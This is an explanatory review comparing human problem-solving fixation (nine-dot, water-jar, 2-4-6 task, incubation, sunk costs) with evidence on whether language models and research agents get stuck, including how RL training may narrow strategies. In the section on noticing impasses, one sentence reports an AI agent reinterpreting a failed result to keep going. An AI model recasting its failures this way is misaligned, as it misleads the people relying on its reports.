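Reverberi and colleagues (2005), in *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?*, reasoned that the outer part of the frontal lobes helps narrow down which moves a person considers, so damage there should make it easier to break the usual rules. On the hardest matchstick problems, 82% of patients with this damage succeeded, compared with 43% of healthy people. The patient group was small, but it's hard to think of another reason brain damage would have helped.

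The other theory comes from MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2001), who suggest that people choose moves that seem to bring them closer to the goal and keep checking whether they are progressing fast enough. People look for a new kind of move only when progress seems too slow. The paper's main example is the nine-dot problem, which involves connecting nine dots in a three-by-three square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Some of the lines have to extend beyond the square, and hardly anyone finds the solution unaided.

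At each step, the solver needs to cover

dots left / lines left

with each remaining line. At the start, this is 9/4, or 2.25. A first line along one side covers three dots, which leaves six for three lines, or two per line. The next two lines along the sides cover two new dots each, so the solver seems to be exactly on schedule. Only the last line falls short. It can cover one dot when two are left.

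The four lines of the correct solution cover three, two, two and two new dots, while lines that stay inside the square cover three, two, two and one. Someone who judges progress by counting dots therefore can't tell a failing attempt from a correct one until the last line. According to the theory, people who can plan several lines ahead realize sooner that an attempt will fail, and are more likely to try something else.

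When Weisberg and Alba (1981) told people working on the nine-dot problem to draw lines outside the square, only about one in five then solved it. This is hard to explain with a simple version of Ohlsson's theory, in which the only obstacle is the assumption that lines must stay inside the square. Relaxing that constraint gives people an enormous number of new lines to choose from, and most of these don't help them solve the problem.

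Ormerod, MacGregor and Chronicle (2002) tested their theory with eight coins. The solver has to move two coins so that every coin touches exactly three others, which is possible only by stacking coins. People were more likely to find the solution when the starting layout offered no move that looked like progress while keeping the coins flat on the table. This fits the theory well, since both layouts had the same solution and constraint and differed only in whether such moves were available.

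Jones (2003), in *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight*, compared the theories on a sliding-car puzzle that neither team had designed. The results partly supported both, but representational change predicted performance better. Progress monitoring mainly explains when people start looking for a new approach, while representational change explains what they then have to alter. Kershaw and Ohlsson (2004) argued that the nine-dot problem has several separate causes of difficulty, so removing one helps only a little. That seems right, and it would explain why so many hints for this puzzle have helped less than the people who tested them expected.

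### Noticing the impasse

In both theories, people start looking for another approach because the current one has failed. Someone who doesn't notice the failure has no reason to drop an assumption or break up a chunk. Luchins's critical problems and the chess position with two solutions are so effective at keeping people stuck because the familiar method works, so people have no need to stop using it.

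People are also poor at sensing how close they are to solving an insight problem. In *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (1987), Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to rate repeatedly how "warm" they felt as they worked. The ratings rose steadily before the solution on algebra problems, but on insight problems they stayed low until just before the answer came. *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* (Metcalfe, 1986) had earlier found that when people felt steadily warmer on an insight problem, they were more likely to be about to give a wrong answer.

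A feeling of steady progress is therefore weak evidence that the framing is sound, and sometimes evidence that it isn't. Failure on the puzzles is unmistakable, such as a dot that no line has crossed. Research rarely fails so clearly, because a researcher can almost always add a control, clean the data again or claim a little less, and so may never reach an impasse. The agent in the battery study, for example, reinterpreted its failed result and kept going.

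Noticing that a method has failed isn't enough to make people abandon it. Most people who fail the nine-dot problem know they have failed, yet they go back to drawing lines inside the square. Bilalić and colleagues cite similar findings from other insight problems, where people returned to a method after it had failed repeatedly.

### What helps people get unstuck

The easiest remedy is a warning. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the shorter jar method, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Without the warning, fewer than one in five did. But people can infer from the warning that there is something to find, and nobody can tell a researcher that in advance. General warnings may also be less effective than experience. Neroni and Crilly (2020), in *How to Guard Against Fixation?*, found that showing people their own fixation worked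 better than telling them about the risk.

Hints work well when they point people to knowledge they already have. In another of Duncker's problems, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and sending it along several roads. About 10% of people solve the tumour problem unaided, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. After reading one such story, 30% did. The figure rose to 75% when people got a hint to use the story or read several similar stories. Many people therefore had the solution in memory but didn't connect it to the problem.

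The traditional advice for people who are stuck is to take a break. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies of incubation, which means setting a problem aside and returning to it later. The average benefit was about 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who takes a break does better than about 61% of those who don't, compared with 50% if breaks made no difference. The benefit was larger for tasks that require many ideas than for insight puzzles with one answer. It was also larger when people had worked on the problem longer before stopping, and smaller when they spent the break on something demanding.

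Breaks may work mainly by letting people forget a bad idea. Vul and Pashler (2007), in *Incubation Benefits Only After People Have Been Misdirected*, gave people word puzzles, some with misleading clues. A break helped only with the puzzles that had misleading clues. If forgetting is the reason, a break should do little for someone who has simply run out of ideas.

The more popular explanation of incubation is that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. Its best-known evidence came from experiments in which distracted people seemed to make better complex choices, such as between apartments or cars, than people who thought carefully. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no such advantage in a large replication. Making a choice differs from solving a puzzle, so the failed replication doesn't rule out unconscious work during incubation, but it weakens the evidence for it.

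McCaffrey (2012), in *Innovation Relies on the Obscure*, proposed a remedy for functional fixedness. The solver divides an object into parts and asks whether each part's description implies a use. If it does, the solver describes the part by its shape and material instead. For example, a candle consists of wax and a wick. "Wick" implies burning, so the solver writes "string", and then, because "string" implies tying, "interwoven fibrous strands".

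In one of McCaffrey's problems, people have to fasten two heavy steel rings together with only a candle, a match and a steel cube. Melted wax is too weak. Someone who describes the wick as a string can scrape off the wax with the cube and tie the rings together with the wick. People trained to describe objects this way solved 67% more problems than a control group.

That is a large effect, but McCaffrey picked problems whose solution depends on an overlooked feature of an object. The technique needs a list of objects, and a researcher who is stuck often doesn't know which part of the project to take apart. It might still help with written assumptions. In the invented hospital example, "alarm signal from the model" implies that the signal must come from the model. Describing it as "any number that changes when accuracy falls" would include the nurse's weekly check of fifty patients.

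In the chess experiment, every expert got unstuck once the position was changed so that the familiar solution no longer worked, even though the change gave them no new knowledge. This remedy is hard to use elsewhere because someone has to know which idea to remove.

### Testing a hypothesis that is too narrow

People solving a puzzle know the goal and need a method, but scientists also have to find out what is true. The psychologist Peter Wason studied a simple version of this task in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, hear whether each set followed it, and announce the rule when they felt sure. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 participants got it right without announcing a wrong rule first.

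Most people started with a guess such as "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets that fitted it, like 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. The answer was always yes, because every set that fits this guess also fits the true rule. Only a set that didn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, could show that it was wrong.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, traced this result to how the guess relates to the rule. Psychologists had long taken it as proof that people seek to confirm what they believe. If the rule had been "even numbers below ten that go up by two", trying 20, 22, 24 would have refuted the guess immediately, even though the person expected a yes. Testing cases that ought to work is often a good strategy, but it can't reveal that a hypothesis is too narrow. Similarly, every experiment within a narrow framing can succeed while better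 options lie outside it.

A small change in wording makes the task much easier. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) told people that there were two rules to find, called DAX and MED. Any set of numbers that broke the original rule, DAX, counted as an example of MED. About 60% got the original rule right at the first attempt. People had been reluctant to look for sets that broke the rule, but they were quite willing to look for examples of MED. In earlier work, the same group had found that telling people to try to disprove their guesses did little to improve their success.

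*Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (Klahr and Dunbar, 1988) describes discovery as a search in two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Klahr and Dunbar developed the theory by asking 20 students to work out what the "repeat" key on a robot tank did. Seven students, whom they called theorists, came up with the right kind of rule by searching their memory and then tested it. The other 13, the experimenters, tried out programs without a definite hypothesis until they saw a pattern, and needed about twice as many experiments as the theorists.

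Both groups often held on to refuted ideas. When a result contradicted the current hypothesis, students kept the hypothesis more than half the time. In a second study, Klahr and Dunbar asked people to list several possible rules before running any experiments, and these participants needed far fewer experiments to find the answer. Listing rules early may have helped because it gave people others to try when one failed.

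### Scientists at work

Dunbar also built a task that comes closer to the failures of research agents. In *Concept Discovery in a Scientific Domain* (1993), students learned some molecular biology and then used a simulated laboratory to find out how certain genes control others. Their training had shown one gene switching others on, so they looked for the gene that did this. But the controlling genes held the others back, so the students kept getting results that didn't fit this idea.

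Some students kept looking for an activating gene. Others set themselves a new goal of explaining the odd results, and they were the ones who discovered inhibition. Both groups had seen the odd results, so the difference was in their goals. In a second version, the students could find an activating gene as well as inhibiting ones. More of them discovered inhibition, apparently because reaching the first goal left them free to take an interest in the other results.

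Scientists in real laboratories handle such results better than students do, though not always quickly. *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995) describes a year in the early 1990s that Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their meetings. Roughly half of their findings were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first and changed the experiment. They began to question the theory when the surprises continued, often because colleagues at the meeting proposed other explanations.

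The mix of backgrounds in a group made a difference. Two of the laboratories had the same problem: proteins stuck to a filter. In one, the members came from different fields, compared the problem with others they had met and solved it at the meeting. In the other, nearly everyone was an expert on the same bacterium, and the group needed weeks of trial and error. This is only one pair of cases, and Dunbar had chosen to study successful laboratories. But it fits the rest of the evidence, since colleagues from different backgrounds start from different assumptions and don't all have to abandon the same one.

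Other experts do worse. Bilalić and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts kept their theories and discounted the events that proved their predictions wrong.

### Staying with a losing investment

People also persist because they feel responsible for an earlier decision. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division would get the first $10 million, while the others learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw how that division had done in the following years and decided how much of another $20 million to give it.

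Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave between $8 million and $10 million on average. The extra money seems to have come from a need to justify the earlier decision, and not just from a belief that a struggling division needs more money, because students who had not made the first choice saw the same poor figures and gave less. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

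The students were spending imaginary money, and managers in real companies have bosses and rivals who may stop them. People can also quit too early. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, found that people often set a budget for a project and quit once they exceed it, even if the next dollar would bring in more than a dollar. They escalated mainly when they had set no budget or had trouble tracking their spending.

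## Whether language models get stuck in the same way

The water-jar and candle problems are poor tests for a language model because its training text almost certainly includes their solutions. A model that solves one may just be reproducing the answer from that text. Researchers have therefore altered familiar puzzles, written new ones, or changed the conditions partway through a task without telling the model.

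### Puzzles with deliberate red herrings

On the British quiz show *Only Connect*, contestants sort a "wall" of 16 words into four groups of related words. The writers plant red herrings, words that suggest a false group. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro seem to form a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst in a group of gay villages.

Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, tested GPT-4 on 494 of these walls. It never solved more than seven, while the show's contestants had solved 285. The researchers then swapped groups between walls at random, which broke up most of the planned red herrings, and GPT-4's best result rose to 68.

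The red herrings clearly hurt GPT-4's performance, but it still failed 86% of the diluted walls, so most of its failures probably had other causes, such as not knowing enough British trivia. People didn't attempt the diluted walls, so we can't tell whether red herrings hurt GPT-4 more than they hurt the contestants.

GPT-4 also had to answer without reasoning first, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Later tests use newer puzzles to avoid memorised answers; *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), for example, used 31 Connections puzzles that the *New York Times* had published since May 2025. On word puzzles, many models with their reasoning mode switched off wrote out very long lists of common categories to try. Few people would have the patience to do this, but it makes a red herring less likely to mislead the models, because they don't stop at the first category that seems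 to fit.

### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to Monday, so that the question still looks like a riddle but has no trick. They made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models and 100 people.

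The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. On the altered riddles, the models gave a trick answer about half the time, compared with 12% for people. Some of the altered riddles ask how something ordinary is possible, which implies a catch, but people answered the same questions, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

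The scores on the original riddles are harder to compare because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but couldn't do this for the models. To check for memorisation, they gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

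Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning. This may be wrong for the two Gemini models. They ran on default settings, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning by default. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop of the nine models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest. If both were reasoning, reasoning alone doesn't prevent the error.

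An earlier study, *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern with logic puzzles. It changed the details of 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variants, often because they repeated the solution to the original. The models date from May 2025 or earlier.

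Models have since improved a great deal on trick questions. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, some of which invite an obvious but wrong answer. Nine people averaged 83.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, while OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led in November 2025 with 76.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, and Tabbit, a site that summarises AI benchmarks, reports 86.6% for Fable 5.1.

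The title of SimpleBench's page is therefore out of date, although a lead of about six questions over a group of nine people doesn't prove much. The test also makes it easier to avoid the obvious answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a hint to look past the surface of the question. The right answer is also always one of the six options, so the model never has to come up with it.

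### New versions of the laboratory tasks

Nobody seems to have published a direct water-jar or candle test of a current model. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) cites the idea but tests Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on ordinary maths problems. It treats the models' need for several steps as a sign of mental set, but a solution can take several steps for many other reasons.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) describes a better equivalent. An agent had to schedule meetings over 90 turns using three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning. Calls to the other groups returned a failure message with no explanation. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer, because it could only find the working group by trying the tools.

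At turn 40, the group of tools that worked either stayed the same or changed to one that had never worked before. The table shows how often each agent completed its task in the next 25 turns. It also gives Ye's accuracy score, with and without an instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, new group | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, with instruction |
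|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

An agent can complete every task and still get a low accuracy score, because the score multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group of tools after each change. An agent that always calls one working tool and one broken tool scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13, after three changes. GPT-5.5 did something similar: it kept trying several groups, which wasted calls but protected it when the working group changed.

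The weaker models more often repeated a fixed routine that left out the working group of tools, despite the failure messages. This looks like the behavior of people in the water-jar experiment who kept using the long rule after it stopped working. But as Ye points out, an agent that uses the wrong tools is only stuck in an old habit if it had settled on those tools before the change. Some of these agents may never have settled on any tools.

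Jhaveri and colleagues changed the rules in Wason's 2-4-6 task so that knowing the famous answer, any increasing numbers, would help little. A set such as −9, 55, −71 fits at least four possible rules: all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one is a multiple of three. The model had 45 turns to state a guess, test a new set and be told whether that set fitted the hidden rule.

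Without any special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Wason's experiment, 21 of 29 people (72%) eventually found the rule, though their rule was different. The models were also scored leniently, because one correct guess counted as a success even if the model later dropped it.

Jhaveri and colleagues measured bias by dividing the number of sets a model tested that didn't fit its current guess by the number that did. In Wason's data, this ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the others. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so like most people, they mainly tested sets that fitted their current guess.

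Reasoning helped the models find the rule without making their tests less one-sided. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its tests became more one-sided, with its ratio falling from 0.50 to 0.14. The model may have generated better guesses or made better use of the answers.

The two-rule wording with DAX and MED, which helps people so much, also helped the six reasoning models, raising their average success from 42% to 57%. But the average for the five models without reasoning fell from 19% to 13%. Models therefore test one-sidedly, as people do, and one of the remedies that works for people also works at least when the models can reason.

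### What models propose when the question comes from real science

Unlike puzzles, research questions usually have no known answers. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the central question and background from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked 26 models to propose hypotheses, then invited the papers' authors to rate some of the hypotheses. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

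The study measured how often models propose a null hypothesis, the claim that an expected effect is absent. The human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. The models still proposed them less often than the human authors when given more of the paper's introduction or access to web search.

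Some of this gap may exist because the authors often had preliminary results when they wrote their hypotheses, and a null hypothesis is much easier to think of after an experiment has found nothing. Proposing a null hypothesis is also different from reframing, because "A has no effect on B" is still about A and B. Both agents in the expert-graded projects of Kirgis and colleagues ended up with negative papers, so models can reach a null result when their experiments lead to one. Bao and colleagues measured what models propose before the models have any results.

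The 19 models without reasoning proposed similar hypotheses for the same paper. The seven reasoning models covered a wider range of ideas, and their diversity did not differ significantly from that of the human authors. This is evidence that language models do not inevitably converge on the same few ideas. However, diverse hypotheses can still share a framing, and in this study the models received the puzzle already stated.

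Bao and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that a program can compare. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, argue that embedding similarity partly reflects wording. In their example, two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. Bao and colleagues got the same results with other embedding models, but those may have the same weakness. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model could therefore be stylistic.

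The scientists preferred familiar ideas too. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and how probable an idea seemed influenced them more than twice as much as how novel it was. They knew the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings.

### Two famous conjectures that turned out to be false

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI systems can depart from received belief. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number, u(n), grows only slightly faster than n:

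u(n) ≤ n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The best arrangements he knew came from square grids, and mathematicians generally expected that nothing would do much better. To disprove the conjecture, someone had to find a fixed number δ above zero for which u(n) exceeds n^(1 + δ) for infinitely many n.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model did this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Someone who believes the conjecture would naturally try to prove the upper limit. Refuting it meant looking for arrangements that beat the grid by a wide margin, though eighty years of work had given little reason to expect any.

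The Jacobian conjecture is about maps whose coordinates are polynomials, such as

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

The Jacobian determinant of a map, computed from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For this map, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The map has a polynomial inverse, which takes (u, v) back to (u − v², v). The conjecture is that every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant has such an inverse. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

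A computer can easily check a counterexample like this by confirming that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

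Easy checking helps a solver go against accepted belief. The solver can test an unlikely idea and discard it with little effort, and if the idea works, other mathematicians have to accept it, however surprising it is. Experts had to verify the unit distance proof, but it too was either right or wrong. The TabPFN agent had no comparable test, only reviews.

Checkable answers probably also help during training. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that models keep improving in maths and coding because right and wrong answers give a clear training signal in those fields. He suspects that the models work by something closer to retrieval than reasoning. But neither result was available to retrieve, and the models' training text would mostly have treated both conjectures as open or probably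 true. Whatever the mechanism, it can produce an answer that contradicts the usual one.

It is less clear whether the models abandoned a framing of their own. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of its model's reasoning, which two human experts had prepared with Codex. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model first tried to prove Erdős right or looked for a refutation from the start. Mathematicians had also done much of the framing, because a precise conjecture already specifies what would refute it. Both cases are also successes, and there is no published count of the conjectures on which the same models got stuck.

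### People and models compared

The table compares people and models on four features. A similarity is "shown" if tests find the same behaviour in both, "suggested" if the tests measure different things but their results are in the same direction, and "only verbal" if the same word describes different processes.

| Feature | People | Models | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of fixation | A familiar problem brings its usual solution to mind | Memorising a riddle goes with errors on its altered version | Shown for the behaviour, only verbal for the mechanism |
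| Noticing an impasse | A feeling of progress can precede a wrong answer | Wrong answers come with complete derivations | Suggested |
| Effect of a break | Helps, especially after misleading clues | A pause changes nothing, but a new session removes old text | Only verbal |
| Effect of expertise | Narrows the search in some studies, protects in others | Memorised puzzles hurt, while stronger models often adapt better | Suggested |

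The evidence on what causes these errors is stronger for people than for models. Luchins had people practise a method, so he could be confident that practice caused their errors. Fascendini and colleagues found only that memorisation and errors go together. The best-known riddles may also be the ones that most obviously look like riddles, which could also explain the errors. Chess players' eye movements suggest that the first idea steers attention, but none of these studies looked for a similar process inside a model. They also didn't test whether a model overlooks an unusual use for an object, so the likeness to functional fixedness is so far only verbal.

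Models often give no outward sign that they have gone wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam, and the models' accuracy fell sharply. But they still explained their answers 92% of the time, compared with 93% without the red herring, and the final answer followed from the reasoning 85% of the time, compared with 86%. A reader who checked only whether the argument was complete and consistent would have missed most of the errors. This resembles the finding that people who feel they are getting steadily closer to solving an insight problem are often about to get it wrong. The similarity is only suggestive, because the exam measured finished answers, not a sense of progress.

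Even an explicit failure doesn't always make an agent change its approach. The weaker agents in Ye's test went back to calling tools that had returned failure messages, much as people working on the nine-dot problem go back to attempts that have already failed.

A pause alone doesn't help a language model, because nothing happens inside it between calls, and if its context is unchanged, it continues from the same text. The nearest equivalent to a break is a new session without the old text, which removes a bad idea more completely than a person could forget it. But the new session still uses the same model. Deng and colleagues describe lists of fitness products from a hundred fresh sessions that converge on the same needs and product forms. Within a session, early ideas also constrain later ones, as they do in people. A fresh start should therefore help when the old context is misleading,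 but much less when the model keeps producing the same idea by itself. That would match the finding that breaks help people mainly after misleading clues, but these studies didn't test this prediction on a research problem.

Experts can be more prone to fixation than novices, according to product design research cited by Deng and colleagues. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) also describes experts as quickly turning to familiar kinds of solution, and notes that some of the most novel product ideas come from users whom existing products have failed. In chess, however, the strongest experts were the least prone to fixation. Results for models are also mixed. Memorising a riddle made models more likely to get its altered version wrong, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop on altered riddles and GPT-5.5 adapted best when its tools changed. Knowing one answer well may increase fixation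 while being good at a whole field reduces it, and most tests of models don't separate the two.

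## How training and context hold an agent to its first plan

An agent can get stuck on its first plan because of its context, its training, or both. It might choose a plan because training made that plan familiar, keep it because the plan fills its context, and then lose the record of the plan's failures when the context is summarized.

Researchers could separate these causes by saving an agent's whole context once its results count against the plan, starting many copies from that point, and changing one thing in each group of copies. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on short reasoning traces. Editing a model's reasoning by hand had a small and unstable effect on its decisions compared with resampling until the model itself wrote a passage with the desired property. A forked research run should therefore use the model's own text where possible.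 Nobody seems to have forked a project lasting several days, so most of the evidence comes from much shorter tasks.

### A context full of the first plan

A language model generates each word based on how well it continues the text so far. In its training text, fifty pages of work on plan A are mostly followed by more work on plan A. An agent with a long record of work on a plan in its context is therefore likely to continue that plan, whether or not it is good.

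*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. In each turn, the model looked up a word's number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers altered the history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate with long histories, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

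Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success instead of continuing the text, or the models may benefit from no longer seeing their reasoning from earlier turns. If the second reason is right, a research agent whose plans and notes stay in its context won't get the same benefit.

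A model can also get stuck on the opening of its own reasoning. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) gave models the first 15% of an answer that had turned out wrong and let them finish it. Accuracy on a US maths competition fell by up to 27.5%, and adding "wait" or "however" after the bad opening didn't restore it. Some of this drop may arise because hard problems produce more bad openings. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing a continued attempt with a fresh one on the same problem, using the same total number of tokens. About a third of its ambiguous midpoints still had success rates between 0.3 and 0.6 after eight attempts, so a doubtful start often leaves both success and failure possible.

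Seeing its earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, gave them advice from a supposed second model, and let them answer again. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition are random variation, but when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer.

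The same model that held too firmly to its own answer also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved a little like this when they conceded claim after claim to reviewers but kept their framing.

Text early in the context can also make later ideas less varied. Deng and colleagues found that giving each session a different persona made ideas vary more between sessions but less within each one. They attribute this to the persona staying in the context and influencing every later idea.

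However, models do correct themselves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful runs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules, and found that the models corrected 451 of the 593 wrong conclusions they had accepted (76%), about the same rate as people, who corrected 11 of 15. Successful runs are a favourable sample, because a model that kept a serious mistake would usually have failed. The error analysis in *PlanBench-XL* (2026) describes failures in which agents drifted off a workable path and didn't return to it, often after they had found the tools they needed.

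To test whether an agent's own text holds it to its first plan, researchers could copy the agent partway through a run and split the copies into groups. In one group, they would delete the plan and the agent's comments on it but keep the raw results. They would leave a second group unchanged. If only the first group proposes new approaches, the agent's own text was the obstacle. A third group, starting from the original question alone, would show whether the model settles on the same plan anyway.

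### Training that favours what already works

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure scores about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model uses a working method in only 1% of its attempts, a group of eight will lack that method 92% of the time.

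Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that a model can lose rarely used methods before they have earned any reward. Training on other problems makes the model more confident in its usual approach, so it uses the rare methods even less. This resembles greedy choice in a bandit problem, where the agent never learns that a neglected arm is better.

Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

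pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. The formula also gives the chance that an agent proposes a particular idea at least once. If the chance of proposing a rare method falls from 10% to 1%, its chance of appearing in 20 tries falls from 88% to 18%. The model's average score may rise at the same time, because it uses a more reliable method more often. Twenty ideas from a single session aren't independent either, so the rare method may be even less likely to appear than the formula suggests.

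### Whether this training narrows what models can find

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models solved more problems when both had many attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

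Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions easier to find but adds no new ones. Models that learned from a stronger model's solutions did gain new ones.

Zhou's results are similar but less clear. On a set of olympiad problems, training raised the score for one attempt from 10.2% to 25.1%, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. A drop that small could be due to variation between training runs. Zhou also reports a 39-point drop on problems that the base model rarely solved. But the paper counts 654 lost problems of this kind in one place and only 201 lost problems of all kinds in another, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

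Others have found that training widens what models can do. Liu, Diao and colleagues report in *ProRL* that much longer training uncovers strategies the base model doesn't reach even with extensive sampling. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, those gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and performance sometimes began to fall.

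Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that reinforcement learning can help an agent solve new problems when it has tools, because it can use one search result to decide what to search for next. They trained a model on 200 questions and tested it on 100 new ones that needed two such linked searches. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved five that the base model couldn't and failed one that the base model solved. This is weak evidence because differences of this size can easily arise by chance. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three.

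Their comparison of two kinds of training is more convincing. A second copy of the model learned to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine linked-search questions that this copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that trained agents solved more problems than their base models, however many attempts both had. The improvement didn't come from better individual decisions. When both versions of a small model faced the same situation, the trained version chose the better action only 43% of the time in a grid game and 47% in programming tasks. After the researchers planted an error, it chose the better action about two thirds of the time. It had little or no advantage early in a run.

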